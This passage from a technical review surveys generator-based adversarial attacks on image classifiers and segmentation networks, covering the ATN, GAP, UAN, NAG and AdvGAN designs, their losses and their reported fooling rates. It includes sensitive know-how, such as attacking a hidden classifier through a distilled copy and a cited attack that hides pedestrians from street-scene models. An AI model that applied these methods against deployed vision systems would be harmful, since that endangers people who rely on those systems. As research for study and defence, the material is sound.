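The gradients from all m classifiers add up at the perturbed image before they reach the generator. An attacker sets the weights λ according to how hard each classifier is to fool. Poursaeed and colleagues trained one universal pattern in this way against VGG-16 and VGG-19 together, mainly to test whether it would work better on a classifier not used in training.

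The logarithm also affects the balance between classifiers. Suppose a non-targeted perturbation has lowered the correct label's probability to 0.01 on the first classifier but only to 0.9 on the second. With equal weights, the gradient at the correct label's logit has a size of about 0.21 for the first and 0.95 for the second, so training concentrates on the classifier that still gets the image right. In a targeted attack, the classifier that already gives the target label a high probability has the stronger gradient, so the attacker may need a larger λ for the other.

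Mao and colleagues note that a GAP generator, like an ATN, handles only one target label. This is true even when the generator is trained against several classifiers.

### Why this is not a GAN in the usual sense

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Isola and colleagues followed the standard procedure of alternating training steps between the two networks.

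GAP resembles a GAN, especially in its universal version, where a generator turns random numbers into an image. *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models* (2021) calls the design "GAN-like", with the attacked network in the discriminator's place. But the attacked network stays frozen, and it returns probabilities for labels, whereas a discriminator estimates only whether an image is real. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* notes this difference in outputs for its own generator. GAP training is therefore ordinary minimisation against a fixed classifier, and does not train two networks against each other as a GAN does.

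Poursaeed and colleagues tried combining the fooling loss with a discriminator's loss. They report in one sentence that the results were worse, but do not explain why. The two losses may conflict, because a discriminator would penalise the patterns that fool the classifier. GAP's scaling step already keeps those patterns small, so a discriminator is less necessary for that purpose than in an attack without a cap.

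### From photographs to street scenes

Semantic segmentation assigns a label, such as road, car or pedestrian, to each pixel. GAP needs almost no changes for this task. The classifier's single list of probabilities becomes one list per pixel, and the target label t becomes a complete map of labels.

The experiments used Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs with 2,975 training and 500 validation images, reduced to 1,024 by 512 pixels. The target was FCN-8s, an early segmentation network built on VGG-16. The baseline was Metzen and colleagues' attack, a universal version of Kurakin and colleagues' iterative method that averages the gradient over the training images at each of its 60 steps.

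Both attacks were meant to make FCN-8s return the label map of one street scene for every photograph. The success rate is the share of pixels whose predicted label matches that map. Some pixels probably match without any attack, since most street photographs have road near the bottom and buildings at the sides.

| Attack | Limit 5 | Limit 10 | Limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues, universal | 80.3% | 91.0% | 96.3% |
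| GAP, universal | 79.5% | 92.1% | 97.2% |
| GAP, image-dependent | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.2% |

GAP's universal pattern did slightly better than the iterative attack at limits of 10 and 20 and slightly worse at 5. The differences were about one percentage point and came from a single target scene, so they are little evidence that the generator is better. The iterative attack also had a refinement that the GAP loss lacks. Metzen and colleagues ignored any pixel that already had the target label with a confidence above 75%, because a change that makes one pixel's wrong label more certain may undo the attack on another.

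Giving the generator the image so it could fit the pattern to it helped most when the limit was tight. The gain over GAP's universal pattern was 7.5 points at a limit of 5 but only 1.0 at a limit of 20. The image-dependent attack also withstood some blurring. At a limit of 10, its success rate fell from 96.3% to 90.1% under a Gaussian blur with a width of 0.75, and to 69.6% with a width of 1.25.

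For non-targeted attacks, the measure is mean intersection over union (IoU). For each label, IoU is the area of overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, and the mean is taken over all labels. The FCN-8s that Metzen and colleagues trained scored 64.8% on clean images. GAP's universal attack reduced the score to 12.8% at a limit of 5 and 4.0% at a limit of 10, while the image-dependent attack reduced it to 6.9% and 2.1% at the same limits.

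A human observer would quickly become suspicious of a street scene unrelated to the camera's surroundings. Metzen and colleagues also tried a subtler attack, which removes pedestrians from the label map and leaves the rest unchanged. At a limit of 10, their universal pattern hid 92% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 86% of the background. The GAP experiments covered only the fixed target scene and the non-targeted attack.

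### A bird in the corner

The choice of norm visibly affects the patterns. Under an L2 limit of 2,000, the universal pattern for VGG-16 contained a bird-like shape in the top left. Poursaeed and colleagues suggest that this shape appeared because it fooled the classifier on the most images. Under an L-infinity limit, the pattern covered the whole picture and changed each pixel by the maximum allowed.

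An L2 limit applies to the change across the whole image, so a generator that changes fewer pixels can change each one more. A limit of 2,000 allows a change of about 5 to every value in a 224 by 224 colour image. If the generator changes only a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, it can change each value there by about 23, enough for a much clearer shape. An L-infinity limit applies to each value separately, so leaving one pixel alone does not allow a larger change anywhere else.

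The targeted universal patterns contained shapes resembling the target, such as a soccer ball or a knot. Image-dependent patterns also contained features of the photograph. The non-targeted ones, however, converged on fairly simple patterns that changed the label of most images, which suggests the generator may not have used much of the information it received.

On Cityscapes, the targeted universal pattern looked like the target label map. Metzen and colleagues had seen the same in their iterative attack, where buildings and fences in the target scene appeared as mostly horizontal and vertical edges. When they gave FCN-8s the pattern without a photograph, it returned a map very similar to the target. They suggest that the attack exploits these networks' useful ability to recognise objects at low contrast. If so, a faint pattern resembling one street scene can override the content of a clear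 photograph of another.

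## What did the other early generators do differently?

GAP's universal generator receives the same random pattern at every training step, so it learns to produce only one perturbation. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) instead drew new random numbers at every step, so one trained network could supply many universal perturbations. In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) did the same and also rewarded the network for making its perturbations differ. The preprints for these two methods and GAP appeared within about four days of each other. AdvGAN followed in early 2018. Its generator takes an image, as an ATN does, but trains against a discriminator, an approach Poursaeed and colleagues had tried and dropped for GAP.

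### Universal perturbations from random numbers

Hayes and Danezis call their generator a Universal Adversarial Network (UAN). It turns a list z of 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution into a pattern δ the size of the image. They shrink the pattern's values with a scale factor ω, add it to a training image, and clip the sum to valid pixel values. The frozen classifier then labels the resulting image.

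The scale starts at about a tenth of the largest value the limit allows and increases whenever the training loss stops falling. With an L-infinity limit of 10, the generator begins with changes of at most about 1. GAP allows the full limit from the first step. Hayes and Danezis do not report a run without the gradual increase, so it is unclear how much it helps.

The non-targeted loss is:

L = max(log p_c − max_{i≠c} log p_i, −κ) + α‖δ′‖

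Here c is the label the classifier gave the clean image, the p values are the classifier's probabilities for the perturbed image, and δ′ = ωδ is the scaled pattern. Training needs no correct labels, since c comes from the classifier.

The first part is a margin loss, which measures how far the original label is ahead of the most likely other label. If their probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, the margin is log 0.7 − log 0.2, or about 1.25. If the perturbation changes these to 0.3 and 0.5, the margin falls to about −0.51. The constant κ sets how far past the decision boundary training should push an image. Hayes and Danezis set it to 0, so only images that don't yet fool the classifier add to the margin loss.

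They took the logarithms because one label usually has a far higher probability than the rest. The softmax divides every label's score by the same sum, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. The margin is therefore the same kind of logit-based loss that worked best for GAP on the Inception classifier. Weng, Luo and colleagues later compared losses for universal perturbations under matched training settings in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023). Margin losses did consistently well in both targeted and non-targeted attacks, but training a generator did not significantly improve the fooling rate over adjusting the pattern's pixels directly.

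The second part of the loss penalizes the size of the scaled pattern, with α set to 4. If a program recalculates ω for every output as a fixed share of ε/‖δ‖, the scaled pattern always has the same norm, and training cannot reduce the penalty. The penalty affects training only if the program treats ω as a constant when it computes the gradient.

For a targeted attack, the margin becomes the log-probability of the most likely other label minus that of the target t, or max_{i≠t} log p_i − log p_t. As with GAP, the patterns resembled the target. For example, those for "golf ball" had a clearly visible golf-ball texture.

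### Does varying the noise cost anything?

For ImageNet, a UAN's last layer alone has about 154 million weights, or 1,024 for each of the 150,528 values in the pattern it produces. Such a network could easily memorise one good pattern and ignore the input noise. If it learned many patterns instead, each one might be weaker.

Hayes and Danezis tested the second possibility by training some UANs on a single fixed noise vector, much as GAP does, and others on noise that changed at every step. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10 under an L-infinity limit:

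| Classifier | Varying noise | Fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| DenseNet | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| VGG-19 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The differences are at most one percentage point and go in both directions, so varying the noise did little or no harm. But the same result would appear if the generator ignored the noise and always produced one pattern.

Hayes and Danezis tested whether a generator produced distinct patterns by comparing pairs of its outputs during training against VGG-19 on ImageNet. They used structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the local structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. The score started low and rose during training, but never passed 0.8. They conclude that the network learned several distinct perturbations, although they acknowledge that the similarity was high. The mean squared difference between the patterns also kept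 growing, but this is weaker evidence because ω gradually increases, which enlarges every pattern and the differences between them.

### Rewarding different patterns

NAG (Network for Adversary Generation) starts from only 10 random numbers, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Its last step applies the tanh function to every value and multiplies by 10, so no pixel can change by more than 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. Raw outputs of 0.5, 1 and 3 become changes of about 4.6, 7.6 and 9.95. This is a soft version of clipping each pixel's change separately, since the gradient shrinks as the change approaches the limit but never reaches zero.

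NAG's fooling loss is L_f = −log(1 − p_c), where p_c is again the probability of the label the classifier gave the clean image. The loss is about 2.3 when p_c is 0.9, and 0.01 when p_c is 0.01. The gradient at that label's logit has size p_c, so images the classifier still labels as before dominate training, as with GAP and UAN. The losses differ more on images the classifier already mislabels. When p_c is 0.0001, the gradient is practically zero for NAG and UAN but still 0.11 for GAP. Ignoring such images suits a universal pattern, because lowering p_c further on them does not raise the fooling rate.

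The fooling loss doesn't reward the generator for using its random input, z. Suppose one pattern fools the classifier on 90% of images and every other pattern fools it on 85%. A generator that ignores z and always outputs the stronger pattern will probably have the lowest loss. Texture networks had the same weakness. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) describes the failure as "a degenerate G which can only generate a single strong UAP", where G is the generator and UAP is short for universal adversarial perturbation.

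Mopuri and colleagues therefore added a diversity loss. One training step goes like this:

1. The generator turns a batch of random vectors into a batch of perturbations.
2. The program adds each perturbation to a different training image.
3. It then shuffles the perturbations and adds them to the same images again, so that every image gets a second, different perturbation.
4. The frozen classifier labels the clean images and both perturbed versions.
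5. The fooling loss uses the clean labels and the first perturbed version. The diversity loss compares the classifier's outputs for the two perturbed versions of each image.

The diversity loss is L_d = −Σₙ d(f(xₙ + δₙ), f(xₙ + δ′ₙ)), where δₙ and δ′ₙ are two perturbations added to the same image xₙ, and d is the cosine distance between the two resulting lists of probabilities. Because the image is the same, any difference in output comes from the perturbations. The distance is close to 0 if both perturbations turn a dog into a "jigsaw puzzle" with high confidence, and close to 1 if one gives "jigsaw puzzle" and the other "otter". Minimising L_f + λL_d, with λ normally set to 1, therefore rewards the generator for causing different mistakes, but not for producing different-looking patterns that lead to the same label.

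Mopuri and colleagues also tried comparing activations in earlier layers of the classifier. Fooling rates on the VGG-F classifier stayed within two percentage points, but the perturbations looked less varied on visual inspection, so they kept comparing final probabilities. They chose 10 random numbers over 50 or 100 for the same reason.

### How diverse were the perturbations?

Mopuri and colleagues measured diversity by counting how many labels together made up 95% of the classifier's predictions on the perturbed ImageNet validation images. Earlier universal patterns pushed most images towards a few dominant labels, which would give a low count. A perfect classifier on clean images would give a count of 950, because the set has the same number of images for each of its 1,000 labels.

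On VGG-F, NAG's perturbations gave a count of 257, compared with 173 for the iterative method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The difference in the spread of mistakes is real, but it does not directly measure how much the patterns differ. The 257 comes from label counts averaged over ten perturbations. Averaging can increase the count even if each perturbation has only a few dominant labels, as long as those labels differ between perturbations. Mopuri and colleagues do not say whether they averaged the older method's counts in the same way. The count also closely matches what the diversity loss rewards, so a generator trained with that loss should do well on it.

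A separate experiment on ResNet-50 changed the weight of the diversity loss:

| Weight λ | Fooling rate | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.26% | 348 |
| 1 | 86.64% | 315 |
| 0.1 | 89.04% | 253 |

More varied mistakes came with a lower fooling rate. The experiment did not include a run with λ at 0, so it does not show whether the generator would have collapsed to a single pattern without the diversity loss. UAN has no such loss and its patterns never became identical, which is some evidence that the generator might not have collapsed. But the two generators have different designs, and the two groups measured different things. Hayes and Danezis also tried and failed to reproduce NAG's results. They could not obtain the code, which Mopuri and colleagues have since released.

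Another test used two random input vectors for a generator trained against ResNet-152 and produced perturbations from ten points on the line between them. The patterns changed gradually, as expected because a network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs. The fooling rate stayed high throughout, which suggests that effective perturbations form connected regions instead of isolated points.

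Varied perturbations could be useful for adversarial training. Mopuri and colleagues expected them to strengthen the defence but did not test this. In a related experiment on CIFAR-10, Hayes and Danezis repeatedly trained a UAN against a VGG-19 classifier and then retrained the classifier on the UAN's images. Each retrained classifier labelled nearly all of the previous generator's images correctly, but a new generator trained against it could fool it again. Over 20 rounds, attack success fell by only 25% before levelling off. The UAN's perturbations were not varied enough to produce a strong defence, though those from a generator with a diversity loss might have worked better.

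### AdvGAN's three-part loss

The generator in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* takes an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x). The sum x + G(x) goes to both the frozen target classifier and a discriminator, which trains alongside the generator to distinguish altered images from originals. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, identifies this discriminator as the difference between AdvGAN and the perturbation version of the ATN. The loss has three parts:

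L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

- L_adv is the fooling loss. The experiments used a logit margin like UAN's, aimed at a chosen target label.
- L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))] is the standard GAN loss, where D is the discriminator's estimate that an image is an unaltered original and E is the average over images. The discriminator's training raises this value and the generator's lowers it. In practice, Xiao and colleagues used a version with squared errors, which makes training more stable.
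- L_hinge = E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)] charges the generator only for the part of the L2 norm above a chosen bound c.

When c is 2, a perturbation with a norm of 1.5 has a penalty of 0 and one with a norm of 3 has a penalty of 1, whereas ATN training penalizes every change, however small. Neither penalty guarantees a limit on the perturbation's size, but Xiao and colleagues compared all their attacks under fixed L-infinity limits, such as 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10.

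Xiao and colleagues call AdvGAN a "semi-whitebox" attack because it needs the classifier only during training, but the same is true of ATNs and GAP.

### Training against a copy of a hidden classifier

AdvGAN can also attack a classifier whose weights are hidden, as long as the attacker can submit images and see the output probabilities. The attacker trains a local network f to imitate the hidden classifier b by minimising the cross-entropy between their outputs, a technique called distillation. The attacker is assumed to have no access to b's training set, so f must be trained on other images. The generator then trains against f, whose gradients are available.

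In the static version, the attacker makes the copy once, using clean images. The copy may then agree with b on clean images but differ on the perturbed ones that matter for the attack, so the generator can exploit weaknesses that only the copy has.

The dynamic version alternates between two steps. The attacker first updates the generator and the discriminator while keeping the copy fixed. The attacker then keeps the generator fixed, submits its latest perturbed images to b, and trains the copy to match b's outputs on both those images and clean ones. If the perturbations rely on a weakness in the copy that b does not share, the copy's next update can remove it.

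The repeated corrections helped most when the copy's design differed from the hidden classifier's. Xiao and colleagues gave their MNIST copy the same architecture as one of the three classifiers they attacked. The dynamic version raised attack success from 87.3% to 94.0% against that classifier, and from 30.7% to 93.4% against one with a different architecture.

This differs from the transfer setting because the hidden classifier's outputs shape the generator throughout training. The attack therefore needs many queries, and the classifier's owner could make it harder by limiting or monitoring them.

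### Does a discriminator help?

Xiao and colleagues tested their loss on MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.3. The attack succeeded 98.3% of the time with the full loss, 91.1% without the discriminator, and 86.2% when they also replaced the hinge with a plain L2 penalty, as in an ATN.

Surprisingly, the discriminator raised the success rate even though it gave the generator an extra demand to meet. Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN's images get past defences because they look closer to real ones, but this does not explain an improvement against an undefended classifier. The discriminator may have stabilised training, or the other settings may have suited the full loss better than the loss without the discriminator. The comparison used one simple dataset, with no repeated runs reported.

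In the AdvGAN study, 50 online workers compared 100 ImageNet photographs with AdvGAN's altered copies. They saw each pair for two seconds and picked the altered image as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would produce. But the perturbations were limited to 0.01, or about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, and most perturbations that small would be hard to see. The study also included no altered images from a generator trained without a discriminator, so it does not show that the discriminator made the images realistic.

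Poursaeed and colleagues reported the opposite, that a discriminator made results worse, but gave no figures. They were discussing universal perturbations, which are easier for a discriminator to detect because every altered image contains the same pattern. This could explain the disagreement, as could GAP's fixed limit or the use of ImageNet instead of MNIST.

Merrigan and Smeaton (2021) tested the discriminator's effect more directly in *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition*. They attacked a face-recognition network with a variant of AdvGAN whose generator receives features from the target network instead of the image. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with or without the discriminator. Removing the discriminator cut training time from 20 to 15 minutes per pass through the data and made training more stable. But when they blurred the altered images,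 success fell to 87% with the discriminator and 59% without it. The discriminator may have discouraged fine speckle, which blurring easily removes.

Merrigan and Smeaton also found that the trained discriminator gave every image, altered or not, a probability of about 0.5. They infer that the discriminator had not trained the generator to hide its changes. In theory, a discriminator would also return 0.5 if the generator hid its changes perfectly, which seems unlikely here because their more successful generators changed the faces considerably.

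Lu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack*, argue that a discriminator is unnecessary if the changes are small enough, because fooling it is not the same as fooling a person. They tested AdvGAN on five classifiers for a ten-label subset of ImageNet. On three, it did not lower accuracy at all. Its images were almost identical to the originals, apparently because the generator had learned to fool the discriminator by barely changing them. On a fourth, DenseNet121, AdvGAN cut accuracy to 10.8%, compared with 19.2% for their own method. These results suggest that AdvGAN is hard to train reliably, but they do not isolate the discriminator's effect, because Lu and colleagues' method also uses a different fooling loss and a second output that concentrates the changes on the main object.

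The generators in GAP, UAN and NAG all fool classifiers without a discriminator. It is less clear whether adding one makes the images look more natural when the size of the change and the success rate stay the same. None of these experiments asked people to compare images made with and without a discriminator.

### The five designs compared

In the table, "extra loss terms" means anything added to the loss that makes the classifier err.

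| Method | Input | Output | Limit on size | Extra loss terms | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATN | image | altered image, redrawn or with an added pattern | none | L2 distance from the original | targeted in all tests |
| GAP | image, or one fixed random pattern | perturbation | scaling to an L2 or L-infinity limit | none | both |
| UAN | 100 random numbers | universal perturbation | scaling, raised gradually to an L2 or L-infinity limit | size of the perturbation | both |
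| NAG | 10 random numbers | universal perturbation | tanh, for an L-infinity limit of 10 | diversity | non-targeted |
| AdvGAN | image | perturbation | L2 hinge in training, L-infinity limit in tests | discriminator and hinge | both, but mainly targeted in tests |

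## How well did the networks fool the classifiers they were trained against?

In the white-box setting, all five designs could fool a classifier on most images, and a few did so on nearly all of them. But the generators did not always beat the older attacks, and in several cases training seems to have missed a better solution.

### ATNs on digits and photographs

The MNIST classifier in Baluja and Fischer's main experiments labelled 98.6% of clean digits correctly. The table gives target accuracy, averaged over ten generators, one for each target digit.

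| Generator | β = 0.010 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 69.1% | 84.1% | 95.9% |
| Convolutional, with a fully connected last layer | 61.8% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
| Convolutional, with deconvolution | 66.6% | 82.5% | 91.4% |

The similarity weight β affected the success rate much more than the generator's design did. Cutting β to a tenth raised the success rate by 25 to 27 points, while designs with the same β differed by at most 7.3 points. An ATN's success rate therefore depends largely on how much distortion the attacker accepts. The fully connected design had the highest success rate at every β but was the worst at preserving the label order. At the highest β, the original label ranked second in 91.7% of its successful attacks, compared with 95.5% for the deconvolution design.

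On ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer tested each of their 20 networks on 1,000 validation photographs, again measuring target accuracy:

| Generator | Form | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR2-Base-Deconv | redraws | 83.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| IR2-Resize-Conv | redraws | 69.8% | 61.4% | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| IR2-Conv-Deconv | redraws | 56.6% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 79.1% |
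| IR2-Base-Deconv | adds a pattern | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 43.2% |
| IR2-Conv-FC | adds a pattern | 79.9% | 78.8% | 0.0% | 85.6% |

The autoencoding networks, which redraw the image, succeeded on 56.6% to 92.1% of photographs. The perturbation networks did well on some labels but failed almost completely on "volcano". This is odd because Baluja and Fischer chose the training settings, including β, in short trial runs with "volcano" as the only target. The settings suited the autoencoding networks, however, two of which did better on "volcano" than on any other label.

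The failure probably comes from training rather than a lack of capacity. IR2-Conv-FC has enough weights to store a whole picture, and it reached at least 78.8% on the other three labels. A perturbation network starts out adding almost nothing to the image, which already keeps the similarity loss low, so training may have stayed close to there. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a second run might have produced a different result.

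Excluding "volcano", IR2-Conv-FC averaged 81.4%, compared with roughly 70% for both IR2-Resize-Conv and IR2-Conv-Deconv, even though it added nearly the same pattern to every photograph. Such a pattern could therefore be as effective as redrawing each photograph individually, at least when its size was not limited.

### Universal patterns against the iterative method

The GAP, UAN and NAG papers all compare their attacks with the iterative method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Under an L2 limit of 2,000, Poursaeed and colleagues report that GAP had higher fooling rates than the iterative method on VGG-16 (93.9% against 90.3%) and VGG-19 (94.9% against 84.5%), but a lower rate on ResNet-152 (79.5% against 88.5%).

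The iterative result shows that a better pattern existed within the same limit and that GAP's training did not find it. Generators can fool this classifier, since Hayes and Danezis reached an error rate of 91.4% on ResNet-152 under the same L2 limit. GAP's weaker result may be due to its U-Net, since the ResNet generator usually did better.

More data are available for the L-infinity limit of 10. The first three columns of results give fooling rates, and the last two give error rates from Hayes and Danezis, who reran the iterative method themselves.

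| Classifier | Iterative, as published | GAP | NAG | UAN (error rate) | Iterative, re-run (error rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 83.7% | 77.6% | – | – |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 84.6% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | – | 87.2% | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception-v1 (GoogLeNet) | 78.9% | – | 90.4% | 80.9% | – |
| Inception-v3 | – | 82.7% | – | 77.1% | 73.8% |

The generators usually fooled the classifiers more often than the iterative method did, though often by only a few points. NAG's clearest gain was 11.5 points on GoogLeNet. Mopuri and colleagues report smaller gains on VGG-F, where NAG reached 94.1% and the iterative method 93.7%, and on CaffeNet, where the rates were 96.4% and 93.3%. Each NAG figure is an average over 100 patterns from one generator, with a standard deviation of 1.6 to 2.8 points. NAG did slightly worse than the iterative method on VGG-16, but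 the difference is well within that spread.

Hayes and Danezis write that their method, UAN, "consistently" outperforms the iterative one. On images not used in training, this holds under the L-infinity limit. UAN did better there on all three ImageNet classifiers and all three CIFAR-10 classifiers, leading by 7 to 9 points on the CIFAR-10 ones. Under the L2 limit, the iterative method did better on four of the six classifiers.

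### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

In the VGG-19 row, UAN scores highest, followed by NAG and then GAP, but these figures don't reliably rank the methods. Hayes and Danezis make this comparison in an appendix, where they list the fooling rates of NAG and GAP as error rates.

The fooling rate and the error rate can differ because classifiers also mislabel some clean images, as the VGG-19 in Hayes and Danezis's tests did with 29% of them. The difference seems modest. For image-dependent attacks, Poursaeed and colleagues report both the fooling rate and the classifier's remaining accuracy, and the error rate is 0 to 3.1 points higher than the fooling rate, with the largest difference on the VGG networks at the smallest perturbation limit. A difference of that size can change the order of methods that are only a point or two apart.

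The amount of training data may matter more. Mopuri and colleagues and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 images from ImageNet's training set and tested on all 50,000 validation images. Hayes and Danezis instead divided the validation set, using 40,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. To see how much the number of images affects the result, Mopuri and colleagues trained NAG against ResNet-152 with sets of different sizes:

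| Training images | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | 61.5% | 73.2% | 78.2% | 87.2% | 91.2% |

Going from 10,000 to 50,000 images added about four points, more than the gap between most of the methods in the earlier table.

The re-run of the iterative method gives a rough idea of how much these differences affect scores. The method scored 77.8% on VGG-19 as published and 82.3% in Hayes and Danezis's test, although its basic design was the same. That 4.5-point gap is as large as UAN's lead over GAP on VGG-19, so the safest comparisons are between methods that one group tested under the same conditions.

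Poursaeed and colleagues compared GAP's 82.7% on Inception-v3 with the iterative method's 78.9% on Inception-v1, an older network, because they had no published figure for that method on Inception-v3. This probably understated GAP's advantage, since the iterative method reached only 73.8% when re-run on Inception-v3. But the 82.7% is uncertain. It comes from a logit-based loss, whereas the VGG results used the least-likely-class loss. A caption elsewhere in the paper also gives 79.2% for a universal pattern against the same classifier, a figure that Hayes and Danezis list under Inception-v1.

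The ATN results are the hardest to compare with the others. They are reported as target accuracy, which makes the attack look weaker than a fooling rate would, but there was no limit on perturbation size, which makes it look stronger. The published figures are not enough to determine the net effect.

### When seeing the image made the attack worse

Poursaeed and colleagues tested GAP's image-dependent and universal generators on the same 50,000 images, so the two types can be compared more directly. The table gives fooling rates for non-targeted attacks under L-infinity limits.

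| Classifier | Universal, limit 10 | Image-dependent, limit 7 | Image-dependent, limit 10 | Image-dependent, limit 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 83.7% | 66.9% | 80.8% | 88.5% |
| VGG-19 | 80.1% | 68.4% | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 82.7% | 85.3% | 98.3% | 99.5% |

On Inception-v3, a generator that took the image as input did far better than a universal pattern, and needed a limit of only 7 to beat it. On VGG-19 it did 4.0 points better at a limit of 10, but on VGG-16 it did 2.9 points worse.

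A generator that receives the image can still output the same pattern for every image, so its best possible result is at least as good as the best universal pattern. If it does worse, training probably settled on a poorer solution.

Without using the photograph, the ResNet generator, like IR2-Base-Deconv, could distinguish positions only by the border padding. The universal generator receives random numbers that differ from place to place, which makes it easier to produce a large pattern with distinct parts. The image-dependent generator may therefore have been unable to reproduce the universal pattern exactly, so its design may explain part of the shortfall.

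The gap is also small enough that it could be due to chance. With 50,000 test images, the choice of images would shift the result by only a fraction of a point. But training is also partly random, and the fooling rates of patterns from a single NAG generator had a standard deviation of 2.8 points on VGG-16. Poursaeed and colleagues report one figure for each case, so a repeat might put the image-dependent generator ahead. Even then, its gain on VGG-16 would probably be small, given that it sees every image it attacks.

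### Choosing the label

Giving the generator the input image helped much more in targeted attacks. Poursaeed and colleagues trained generators against Inception-v3 for ten randomly chosen target labels, with an L-infinity limit of 10. Average target accuracy was 52.0% for universal perturbations and 89.1% for image-dependent ones.

The target labels illustrated in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* did better than the universal average, with 74.1% for "soccer ball", 63.6% for "knot", 62.2% for "teapot" and 61.8% for "finch". Two of them also appear in the image-dependent results, "knot" at 95.0% and "teapot" at 90.6%. The gains are probably so large because a single targeted pattern has to bring every photograph to the same label from very different starting points, while a non-targeted one only has to push each photograph across some decision boundary.

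Hayes and Danezis got similar results for targeted universal patterns. For three randomly chosen labels ("golf ball", "broccoli" and "stone wall"), success on Inception-v3 ranged from 53.3% to 65.4%. Average success was higher on ResNet-152 (67%) and lower on VGG-19 (48%), although UAN's non-targeted attack produced a higher error rate on VGG-19 than on Inception-v3.

### Generators with tight limits

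AdvGAN had the highest reported success rates. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* reports that the attack succeeded 97.1% to 98.3% of the time on three MNIST classifiers, with pixel changes limited to 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8 on a 0 to 255 scale, it succeeded 94.7% of the time against a ResNet and 99.3% against a Wide ResNet.

Xiao and colleagues also report a 100% success rate on Inception-v3, with a randomly chosen wrong label for each photograph and a limit of about 2.5 out of 255. GAP reached 89.1% against the same classifier with a limit four times as large. The AdvGAN test used only 100 photographs, but the small sample isn't enough to explain the difference, since a method with a true success rate of 90% would almost never succeed 100 times in a row. Given Lu and colleagues' failures with AdvGAN on ImageNet, the 100% may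 depend on settings that are hard to reproduce.

Success rates were much lower against a defended classifier. Xiao and colleagues attacked a public MNIST network that had been trained on images from the iterative attack PGD. AdvGAN was the strongest of the attacks they compared, but it only reduced the network's accuracy to 88.93%. PGD reduced it to 93.79% and an optimization attack to 91.69%.

Other evidence suggests that generators are less effective when the limit is small. Dong and colleagues compared their capped version of the ATN with iterative attacks on Inception-v3. With a limit of 16, a generator trained on the classifier's predictions had a fooling rate of 97% to 98%, and one trained to change the classifier's internal features had a rate of 91%. PGD and a variant with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, each reached 99%. The one-step fast gradient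 sign method reached 71%.

At perturbation limits of 2, 4 and 6, the generator did poorly, while the momentum attack kept a high fooling rate. Part of this difference may be due to clipping, because Dong and colleagues trained generators only for limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 and clipped their output to test other limits. But clipping would not explain the poor results at 4, since that limit had its own generator. An iterative attack can make corrections for each photograph, whereas a generator has to get the whole perturbation right in one pass, which is easier when a larger limit leaves more room for imprecision.

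Dong and colleagues also shrank and enlarged the altered images before classifying them. The generator's fooling rate fell from 97% to 54%, the momentum attack's from 99% to 63%, and PGD's from 99% to 36%. In a similar test with a limit of 16, Poursaeed and colleagues blurred GAP's images. The strongest blur undid 8.0% of GAP's successful attacks, compared with 23.0% for Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method. In both tests, generated perturbations held up better than those of a plain iterative attack, but in the first test the momentum attack held up better than the generator.

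### Several classifiers at once

One generator can fool several classifiers if it is trained against all of them, though usually less effectively than a separate generator for each. Mopuri and colleagues trained a single NAG generator against seven ImageNet classifiers and got an average fooling rate of 80.1%, compared with 88.0% for seven separate generators. GAP's joint pattern for VGG-16 and VGG-19 scored 3.4 and 4.8 points lower than patterns made for each network alone.

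ATNs showed the opposite effect. With β at 0.005, a generator that Baluja and Fischer trained against three MNIST classifiers had a 93.6% success rate on the main one, compared with 82.5% for a generator trained against that classifier alone. This is probably because the loss function included a fooling loss for each of the three classifiers but only one similarity loss, which in effect lowered β. The higher success rate may therefore have come with larger changes to the digits.

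### When does training pay for itself?

A generator saves computation only if the attacker has enough images to attack. Training each ImageNet ATN for 6,400 steps of 20 images took 128,000 classifier gradients, one per training example. A ten-step iterative attack needs ten gradients per image, so it would use the same number on 12,800 images.

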